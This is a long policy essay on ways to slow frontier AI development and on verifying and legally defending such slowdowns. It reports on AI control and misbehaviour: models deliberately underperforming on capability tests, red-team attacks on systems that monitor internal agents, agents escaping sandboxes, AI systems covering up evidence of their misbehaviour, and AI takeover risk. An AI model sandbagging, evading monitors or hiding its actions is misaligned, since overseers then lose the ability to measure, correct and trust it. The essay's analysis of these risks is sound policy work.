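They also leave open how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause. They want a very high threshold because pausing is so disruptive, but one set too high would let dangerous models through. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, though the word "sufficiently" probably accounts for much of that agreement.

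The simplest way for a developer to avoid a halt is not to test, and Alaga and Schuett expect some to try. A developer could also test half-heartedly, or train a model to perform below its ability on the tests. Developers have a strong incentive to do so because a single failed test would halt their most valuable work.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, suggests a gentler response than stopping work when automated AI research crosses a danger threshold. Companies would have incentives to move resources from the risky research to serving customers or to making further automation safer. This approach would limit the resources going into the risky research only once there was evidence of danger, so companies would avoid the limit if the danger never came.

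The AI Futures Project prefers a gate based on risk rather than capability. Several outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would lead to catastrophe. A weighted average of their estimates would have to stay below a legal limit, for example 1% a month.

That figure comes from an illustration, which assumes that going at full speed from AI that fully automates coding to AI that is better than top experts at nearly all mental work would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The assessors judge that regulation could cut this chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Dividing the remaining risk among three companies gives roughly 1% per company per month. As a check, three companies that each create an independent 1% risk every month would together reach 40% after about 17 months.

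A monthly cap doesn't limit the total risk, however. If the same companies took three years and stayed exactly at the cap, the combined risk would be about 66%. A slower transition is safer under this rule only if the monthly risk also falls, so a regulator would need to tighten the cap as the transition lengthened or set a separate limit on the total. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that even 1% is enormously high, and compares it with the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic aircraft failure per billion flight hours.

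A risk cap is attractive because a company can meet it without slowing down. It could choose a less efficient but safer design, pay for better monitoring, or withdraw a model it had caught misbehaving. It could also go faster when the case for safety was strong. The weakness is that risk estimates depend on the assessors' judgement. Companies would press assessors for low estimates, and a government could pressure them to punish a company it disliked. The assessors might also reward low risk this month at the expense of research that helps only in the long run.

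### Speed limits

Some speed limits would set a minimum age for models used in AI research. The AI Futures Project suggests that developers be allowed to use a model to conduct or assist AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier, though they could sell a new model immediately. Customers would then have access to each model before it helped build its successor, the reverse of what happens now when a company uses a model internally before releasing it. The rule would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape the next model to suit itself.

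Amodei has proposed a shorter wait, which the law would require when a new model is much stronger. It would last 60 to 90 days, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026). Anthropic has meanwhile adopted an experimental 14-day wait covering research that makes models more capable.

A fixed wait slows development little when each generation takes a long time to build, but its effect becomes large as build times shrink. For simplicity, the table assumes that work on the successor stops completely during the wait.

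| Time to build a successor with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 134 days | 210 days |
| 30 days | 44 days | 120 days |
| 7 days | 21 days | 97 days |

For a developer that needs four months per generation, a 14-day wait adds only 12% to the development time. If AI systems could build a successor in a week, the same wait would triple the time. A 90-day wait would allow at most four generations a year, and a 14-day wait at most 26, however fast the research became. Staff and older models would keep working during the wait, so the delays would be shorter than those in the table.

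A waiting period needs a clear starting point. SB 27 includes a waiting period of unspecified length that starts at the last change to a model's weights, its trained parameters. A developer could improve the tools and instructions around the model without changing the weights, and so without restarting the period. If a law applied only to a "much stronger" model, a developer could advance in small steps, none large enough to count. Auditors would also have to decide when an engineer's use of a model amounts to AI research, and if safety work were exempt, companies could mislabel other work as safety work.

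Exemptions for small models may be the biggest loophole. The limits in SB 27 apply only to models that took more than 10^25 computing operations to train. Lifland and colleagues think algorithms have improved so much that a new model just under that line could probably outperform the older, larger models a company could still use during a wait of several months. The company could then do its research with the new small model and hardly slow down. They recommend removing or revising the exemption.

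Anthropic's other voluntary step, delaying the pretraining of its next model, is harder to classify. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns general abilities from a huge body of data. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed it from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. According to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026), Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety and security were not good enough by January. That condition makes the delay a safety gate, with Anthropic setting the standard and judging whether it has been met.

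Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards while smaller research projects continued, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. The pre-training delay sets Anthropic back, but outsiders can't easily judge by how much because only Anthropic knows how ready the run was. The 14-day wait is less than a quarter as long as the shortest wait Amodei wants in law. The disadvantage of waiting while competitors continue probably explains much of the difference.

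### Slowing down early or late

An input limit and a waiting period that were similarly strict overall would add time at different points. For example, a developer might need 12 months to automate its research and then only three months to reach AI far beyond human experts, because the automated research is so fast. An input limit that made everything three times slower would stretch the first stage to 36 months and the second to nine. Of the 30 months gained, 24 would come before the research was automated. A waiting period would add less time to the first stage, when generations arrive slowly, and proportionally more to the second.

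The AI Futures Project considers the later months more valuable because haste is more dangerous when models are stronger, and because stronger models can do more of the alignment and governance work in the time gained. Amodei made a similar argument against the 2023 pause, saying that the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much. On this view, most of the slowing under a constant percentage cap comes too early, while a risk cap could in principle save the slowdown for when it was most needed.

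But a plan to slow down late might never be carried out. A government could change its mind, or not agree that AI had reached the milestone until it had passed a more dangerous one. Starting early builds experience, sets a precedent, and can give companies time to improve their security before they have a model worth stealing. In August, the AI Futures Project's staff disagreed about whether strict limits would already be good, but all favoured trying out moderate ones immediately.

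By December, one of the group's forecasters gave a 50% chance that AI systems would match the best human AI researchers by May 2027, a month after the limits in SB 27 would begin. The others gave dates later in 2027. Lifland and colleagues therefore worry that the bill would slow AI progress too little and too late. These forecasters expect unusually fast progress. If they are wrong by several years, most of the burden of a cap that started in April 2027 would fall long before the dangerous period.

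Combining the methods would hedge against such errors. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the users elifland and romeo (2026) slightly prefer a cap on research computing power to a waiting period but would ideally use both. The cap would slow progress immediately, and the waiting period would become the main constraint as AI systems did more of the research. They think the two are close enough in value that campaigners should push for whichever is more feasible. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger, whom they were answering, would rather restrict companies' internal use of new models than reallocate chips.

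*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues for limits that governments can adjust, such as a cap that rises at a chosen rate or a tax that can go up or down. Nobody can predict the critical period exactly, and a complete stop too early would also keep people from learning when it will come. Adjustable limits therefore seem better, although each adjustment would give companies another chance to lobby.

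### Could a slowdown store up a later jump?

Critics of pauses worry about an "overhang", in which chips and ideas accumulate while a restriction lasts and then cause a sudden leap when it ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that this would happen only if both the restriction ended or failed suddenly and developers could catch up with most of the progress they missed.

Both conditions are plausible for an input limit. Suppose the company with 100,000 chips doubles its stock during a year under the 70% rule, with 15% left for capability research. If the law lapsed overnight and the company returned to its previous allocation, its research chips would jump from 30,000 to 128,000. Catching up would still take time, because the company would have to run the experiments it had missed while those chips were serving customers. Raising the cap in steps would be safer. Under a waiting period,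 models build up instead of chips. If a nine-month rule ended abruptly, research staff would gain access to nine months of stronger assistants in a day.

The AI Futures Project calls this unused potential "dry tinder" and considers it a greater problem for long international agreements than for a domestic slowdown of about a year. The objection seems to me to bear more on how a slowdown should end than on whether to have one. It is a strong argument against any arrangement that one participant could end at will, because every participant would then have a reason to leave first, for fear that a rival would suddenly jump ahead.

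### What would anyone do with the time?

Slowing down helps only if someone uses the extra time well. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a developer that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. Slower capability research lets safety knowledge build up before each new level of capability arrives, but it also keeps the world exposed to each level for longer. In a case where the chance of catastrophe at full speed was assumed to be 75%, moving computing power from customers to safety research, with more of it early on, cut the chance to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research lowered it by at most one more percentage point.

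In this model, more safety work matters much more than more time. The model's probabilities are assumptions, and it limits how long any capability may be delayed, so it could not show what a very long slowdown would achieve. It still shows a weakness of the 70% rule, which on its own would give the freed chips to customers and none to safety. The AI Futures Project's separate minimum for safety research is meant to address this.

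Some uses of the time need no scientific breakthrough. OpenAI tightened its security rules during its pauses, and Anthropic's transferred staff have similar work to do. Leicht thinks outsiders would benefit too, because companies could repair software before attackers had the next model and legislators could pass a bill within one model generation. Alignment is harder, and nobody can say how many months of work would be enough. A slowdown is therefore easier to justify if it has a list of tasks and a review date than if it lasts until alignment is solved.

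Biologists managed a pause of this kind in the 1970s. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They were mainly worried about giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and inserting DNA from animal viruses. Researchers appear to have complied. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments, but that the most dangerous experiments should remain banned. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in June 1976.

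The biologists had several advantages over AI developers. Their letter covered a few experiments that any specialist could recognise, while a slowdown in AI would cover the main business of some very large companies. Relatively few laboratories could do the work, and most depended on public money that funders could withdraw. The scientists also knew how to use the pause, since microbiologists already had sealed cabinets and weakened strains of bacteria to build on. Hardly anyone stood to lose much money by waiting. Genentech, one of the first companies to sell products made with the technique, was founded in April 1976, more than a year after the moratorium ended.

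## How could anyone check that every developer is slowing down?

Rivals had only OpenAI's word for its pauses in the summer of 2026. To check a slowdown independently, an inspector would need to observe four things, and each kind of limit depends on a different mix of them:

- how many chips a developer controls and what they are doing, which shows whether it has kept to an input limit
- when each training run starts and ends, and how large it is, which matters for a pause or a waiting period
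- what the developer's unreleased models can do, since a safety gate achieves little if the company tests only the models it sells
- which models take part in AI research, because a waiting period bars new ones from that work

A company could break a waiting period by letting its engineers use a new model early, which would not require buying a chip or starting a training run. Counting chips would not reveal this, so an agreement would need to combine several methods of checking compliance.

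### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators can in principle observe all four. Amodei calls them the key step in verifying any promise to slow down and compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

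Someone with a desk in the building can ask an engineer why a project labelled as safety work is using the newest model. But six people can see only a little of what happens at Anthropic. The company had about 5,600 staff in July, according to the LinkedIn headcount used for the open-letter tally, and its agents write most of its code. The six have to rely heavily on the company's own logs and monitoring, which have gaps. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that watch Anthropic's internal agents, and a METR and a Redwood employee later did the same at OpenAI. METR reported these exercises in March and October 2026, and both found new vulnerabilities.

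Donations fund METR, though AI companies give it access to models and the tokens to run them. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, which gives Accenture a reason to please it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better, and that no standards for such work yet existed.

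Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), but it can remove confidential details. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material.

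Such redactions keep rivals from learning how close the race is, but rivals who cannot weigh the evidence themselves have to trust METR's judgement. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks nobody should trust that judgement. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The essay also describes METR as too small for the job and notes that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

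Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank regulator's powers. But access matters more than authority for checking a slowdown, because an evaluator only has to find a violation and report it. If Anthropic expelled its evaluators during a slowdown, its rivals would have good reason to suspect it of cheating.

Altman pledged in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, and it has partly done so. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but finds that the arrangement falls short of employee-level access. Google and Meta have taken part in a narrower pilot with Anthropic and OpenAI, which METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The pilot assessed the danger from misaligned agents inside the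 companies, not whether any of them was slowing down.

### Accounting for computing power

An input limit needs bookkeeping. Larsen and Dean propose a system with four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who started it, how long it ran and on what type of chip. For research jobs, the log also records the code and data.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit. AI and human reviewers then separate work that improves capabilities from work that does not.
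3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and describes about 30 randomly chosen projects that it has classed as not improving capabilities.
4. An outside auditor verifies the figures.

The random sample favours projects that use a lot of computing power, so it is likely to include a large mislabelled one. If mislabelled work used 10% of the chips in the sampled group, 30 draws would include some of it about 96% of the time. If it used 1%, the chance would be only 26%. The auditor would still have to recognise that the work was mislabelled.

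Larsen and Dean concede that the basic version would not withstand a company determined to cheat. With extra safeguards, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a developer with a 15% cap on capability research could be using 21%. The cap would still slow it down, but tighter caps need more accurate accounts. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, which leaves only 5% for capability research, the same error would more than double what the company could use.

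The hardest part is deciding which work counts as capability research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather include a harmless project than miss one that advances capabilities, and they would ignore activities that need little computing power. They note that the simplest definition would count everything a company does, which would be impossible to evade but would leave no room for safety research.

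The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that used chips set aside for this research to improve its models would then pay the full cost of discoveries that its competitors got for free. Auditors would mainly have to check that the company had published everything. However, companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which could make the research less useful.

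Customers' work is also hard to check. Some customers do not allow the developer to keep their text, so the logs would show how much computing power they used but not what they used it for. A partner firm with the same terms could secretly do research for the developer.

Companies have tried only parts of this system. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its computing power, and reports how much of its AI research is done by AI and how well it oversees its agents. Anthropic plans to have embedded evaluators monitor these figures.

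### Data centres and chips

A company's accounts cover only the chips it admits to using. Outsiders could look for others from a distance or through the chips themselves:

| Technique | What it can detect | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, building permits and power use | Large data centres | What the chips are computing, and small sites | Researchers already use it to estimate the size of known sites |
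| Chip sales records | Purchases missing from a company's accounts | Smuggled chips, or chips rented through another firm | Possible now if sellers must report |
| Timing a chip's reply to a server at a known location | Chips that are not where their owner claims | What the chips are computing | Nvidia had built optional software by December 2025 |
| Monitors on the cables between chips | Traffic typical of a large training run | Training disguised as other work | Proposal |
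| Tamper-resistant records inside chips | A training run that differs from what the company declared | Older chips without the feature | Proposal |

The last technique could work without showing the inspector everything. In a design Yonadav Shavit published in 2023, chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model's weights during training. The company later gives the inspector a record of the run. The inspector repeats a few randomly chosen stretches of the run and checks that the resulting weights match the stored fingerprints.

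*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) concluded that governments could eventually combine six largely independent methods of checking compliance. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. In 2025, engineers had not yet built or stress-tested many of these technologies. An agreement that began in 2027 would probably have to rely on satellites, sales records and people on site.

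### Why computing power is a weaker guide than it was

These techniques are better at finding chips than at measuring progress, which depends less and less on the size of a training run. In December 2026, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10^26 computing operations. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so most of that year's Claude models appear to fall below its threshold.

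Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability several-fold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. These estimates are very uncertain. If the fall is fivefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 4 × 10^24 in two years. On Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, a 100-day training run would need roughly 29,000 chips today and about 1,200 in two years. Satellites could find a data centre that held 29,000 chips, but 1,200 would fit inside an ordinary commercial one.

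Chip counts can still help inspectors identify who is able to push the frontier forward, but they are much less useful for identifying who could secretly copy last year's best model. The LessWrong user backslashN calls Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed international agreements, because they assume that inspectors can monitor every cluster large enough to matter. That judgment is a little too strong. Another user, Vladimir_Nesov, replied that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. Discovering better algorithms also takes many experiments, and in Larsen and Dean's example a company uses nearly two-thirds of its computing power for capability research.

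### Pretraining loss

An agreement could instead rely on measurements of the models. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed in November that developers compare pretraining loss. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and loss is the model's average penalty for poor predictions. If the model gives probability p to the token that comes next, the penalty is −ln p, so a model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of about 0.69. Perplexity expresses the same result as a number of equally likely choices, in this case two.

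Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so loss should give warning of them no matter how much of the research AI has done. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.7. He suggests common limits based on loss and other measurements, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to the tools that read a model's written reasoning.

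OpenAI also published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR (Cotra and Denain, 2026), found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Assuming natural logarithms, the probability the models typically assigned to the correct token grew by about 2% a year in the first period and 17% a year in the second.

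The newer trend covers less than a year. OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the bend in the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports both points but doubts that Ord is right.

A larger problem with using loss as a speed limit is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. In his December reply to Pachocki, Kaplan compared OpenAI's models on a single score for general ability, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports some of the results in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites GPT-4o, which had about the same loss as o3 but scored 127.

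A limit on loss alone would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has models practise in thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, and so have a lower loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total penalty of 1,000. If one divides it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.56. Dividing the total by the number of characters would remove most of this difference. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could fairly easily create a shared set of test texts (*Analysis of limiting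 pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

Larsen and colleagues worry more about cheating. A company could build a highly capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, so it would appear far less capable than the limit allows. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones unless they read the training code and data. They might also need to train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a limit on loss, because companies could start with it and correct its faults as they appeared.

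### Capability indices and deliberate underperformance

Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Overall ability is the easiest to express as a single number. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score by statistically estimating the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial summary, explains that this lets an inspector compare models that have not all taken the same tests. Kaplan's comparison used Anthropic's own version of the index.

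The index reflects reinforcement learning, so it shows much more progress than loss does. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. But Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's published figures show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. An inspector who watched only OpenAI's loss would have missed most of the progress in that period.

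But a model that underperforms on purpose would make the index inaccurate, whether or not its developer trained it to do so. The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could probably detect developers who cheat this way. Inspectors could briefly train the model on research tasks, since a model that already has a skill should recover it quickly. AI auditors could also search the company's records for signs that it had trained the model to underperform.

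Inspectors should not count on these methods continuing to work. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising tests, and today's main ways of auditing their alignment to become less reliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that abilities useful for AI research were also becoming harder to measure. A model is probably less able to fake its pretraining loss, because developers can measure that loss before reinforcement learning has taught the model to pursue goals.

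### Secret projects and whistleblowers

Inspectors cannot test a model they do not know exists. A company might rent chips through another firm, or train an undeclared model on chips it had declared for another purpose. Employees are the people most likely to notice. The AI Futures Project thinks that if penalties were harsh, staff interviews and legal protection for whistleblowers might be enough to verify how a company divides its computing power, though it would still prefer on-site auditors.

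Whistleblowing works best when a project needs many people. As AI systems do more of the research, a few executives and many AI agents might be able to run a secret project with few human witnesses. The agents might not leave a reliable record either. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems were beginning to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour, and said companies should protect their logging tools as critical security infrastructure.

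California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, already bars large developers from punishing staff who report serious dangers or violations of the law to the authorities. It protects only employees whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety risks, so an engineer on a secret training run might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Larsen and Dean recommend that companies include their computing figures in that framework. An employee who exposed false figures would then have a much stronger claim to be reporting a breach of the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for these companies. Larsen and Dean would therefore move the figures to financial disclosures or another channel with serious liability as soon as possible. They expect this would make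 chief executives and boards check the figures themselves, though it would not stop executives who were willing to lie.

### How certain must inspectors be?

Verification can be imperfect as long as inspectors are likely to detect a violation early enough for the other developers to respond before the violator gains a decisive lead. Nuclear inspectors use a similar standard. If a country diverts 8 kilograms of separated plutonium, roughly enough for a first bomb, the International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect it within about a month.

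Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance of discovering a secret project each month. If the project needs a year to gain a decisive lead, they have a 93% chance of finding it in time. If it needs six months, the chance is 74%, and if it needs two, only 36%. To have a 93% chance of finding the two-month project, they would need a 74% chance of detection each month. Verification therefore has to become much faster as AI speeds up research and leaves inspectors less time.

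How certain detection must be also depends on the size of the penalty. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a developer gained one point by racing, and a guaranteed fine of two points was enough to deter it. If inspectors sometimes miss violations, the same fine deters racing only when the chance of detection is above 50%. With a fine of five points, a chance above 20% is enough.

Combining methods helps if they fail for different reasons. Three independent methods that each have a 20% chance of detecting a violation in a given month would together have a 49% chance. But evaluators, computing accounts and capability tests all depend on access that the company provides, so one well-organised deception could defeat all three. Satellite images and chip sales records are useful partly because the company does not control them, and they matter more where a government refuses to admit inspectors.

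The methods available at the end of 2026 look sufficient to verify moderate limits on American developers that admit inspectors. A very tight cap would be harder to check because small errors would matter more. A slowdown late in the automation of AI research would also be harder to check because a few weeks might be decisive. On 5 November, METR published its assessment of Anthropic's October research. If a company could build a new generation of models in a week, it might build several before such a report appeared.

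## May competing companies lawfully agree to slow down?

Even if inspectors could verify a slowdown, US antitrust law might forbid companies from agreeing to one. Antitrust law protects competition, mainly by stopping rivals from fixing prices or dividing up customers and by blocking some mergers. It rests on the idea that customers do best when companies compete. A slowdown agreement would limit that competition, even if every company signed it out of fear of a disaster.

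The central rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A company that slows down by its own choice does not break this rule, because Section 1 requires an agreement. OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 and Anthropic's delayed pretraining run therefore raise no Section 1 problem unless rivals arranged them together. The agreement need not be in writing, since courts can infer one from what companies tell each other and how they then behave.

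### Two ways of judging an agreement

Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so courts treat only unreasonable restraints as illegal. They condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, "per se", meaning without asking about motives or effects. Agreements to limit output usually belong to the same group, because they reduce what customers can buy or raise the price.

Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which usually has three stages:

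1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices or lowering quality.
2. The companies show that it also benefits competition, perhaps by creating a product that none of them could offer alone.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have brought the same benefits. Otherwise the court weighs the harm against the benefits.

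Courts judge some agreements to limit output under the more lenient rule of reason. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied it to colleges' limits on televised football games because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some things, though the colleges still lost. AI developers could hardly use that argument to defend a delay, since each can build and sell a model without its rivals' cooperation.

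### Sharing findings, adopting a test and agreeing to wait

If OpenAI told Anthropic about a flaw like the one that let OpenAI's agents out of their sandboxes, a court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason. The exchange would probably be lawful, because it makes products safer without limiting what anyone sells. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, already runs a voluntary information-sharing arrangement (Felstead 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*).

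The danger is that a safety report on an unreleased model could also disclose its abilities and launch date, letting rivals plan around them. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety, but only models already on the market. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may explain why they left out unreleased models. Companies could reduce the risk by sharing safety flaws and fixes but not release schedules.

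Courts would usually judge a common test under the rule of reason too. Industries often set shared standards, but companies can use one to shut out a competitor. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a private fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its code. The Supreme Court refused to shield the steel conduit makers from antitrust liability. AI developers would face less antitrust risk if neutral experts designed the test and smaller companies had a say. Each developer would also have to decide for itself what to do about a bad result, because an agreement not to release models that failed would turn the test into a limit on output.

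An agreement to delay models carries by far the greatest legal risk. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines the versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023. If each developer decides alone whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk. If developers sign a pact to pause together, they promise to limit supply, and a court could hold the pact illegal per se. Separate contracts with the same auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still halt another company's work.

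Felstead also identifies a conflict between antitrust law and verification. The commitments, notices, inspections and penalties that make a pause effective would also prove in court that an agreement existed. A vague understanding would be harder to prove, but nobody could check whether the companies were keeping to it.

### Is safety a defence?

The Supreme Court considered a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred members from competing on price, so a client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, careless work and so endanger the public.

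The Court did not decide whether that was true. It held that Congress had already chosen competition, so a defendant cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. It called the society's argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" (quoted in Felstead). It also reasoned that exempting potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act.

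The ruling undermines AI developers' case for a slowdown, which is that competition makes them careless. It would count against them even under the rule of reason, because a court applying that rule weighs only benefits to competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, since the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. The second reason is weak, because a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. The scale of the danger is a better reason to treat AI differently, but no court has yet accepted it.

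Developers could instead argue that their agreement helps competition. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, so a shared standard might help them compare products. This argument supports agreeing on a common safety test much better than it supports agreeing to a delay.

The US government has also challenged competitors who worked together on a public problem. In January 1969, the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association over their joint work on smog. The companies had agreed to share patents on pollution controls without charging royalties, which meant that none could gain much by inventing a better device first, though the agreement looked public-spirited. The department alleged that they had conspired since 1953 to avoid competing over these controls, and had agreed not to install certain devices before set dates.

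The carmakers settled that October without a trial or any admission of guilt. The settlement took the form of a consent decree, a court order that barred them from conspiring to hold back pollution controls. A settlement does not bind later courts, and the parallel with AI is imperfect because the carmakers allegedly delayed a safeguard, while AI developers would delay the hazard. Still, the case shows how cooperation on safety can remove the reward for outdoing rivals, and Amodei's "race to the top" depends on that reward.

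### European law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the European counterpart of Section 1, prohibits agreements that restrict competition, expressly including those that limit "technical development". The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. It can also act against agreements made outside Europe if they affect the European market, so an American exemption alone would not protect the developers.

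In July 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler also took part but escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. All three made diesel cars that clean their exhaust with a fluid called AdBlue. Between 2009 and 2014, they agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and the distance a car could travel between refills. They also assured one another that none would clean exhaust much better than the law required. The Commission reduced the fines because it had never before treated an agreement purely about technical development as a cartel.

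The Commission also told the carmakers that some of their cooperation was lawful, including standardising the opening of the tank, discussing quality standards for the fluid and developing a software platform for dosing it. A common safety test for AI developers would resemble this permitted work, but an agreement not to exceed a given level of capability would resemble the conduct the Commission prohibited.

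Article 101 allows a restrictive agreement if it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, is no more restrictive than necessary and leaves real competition in the market. Developers might argue that a safer model is a better product, but they would struggle to show that an agreement to improve models more slowly promotes technical progress.

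### The lawsuit of September 2026

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. They hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, they seek an injunction and damages of three times their losses (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

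The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay of 12 September as an offer and his rivals' approving replies as acceptance. They allege an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs say this sequence shows that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

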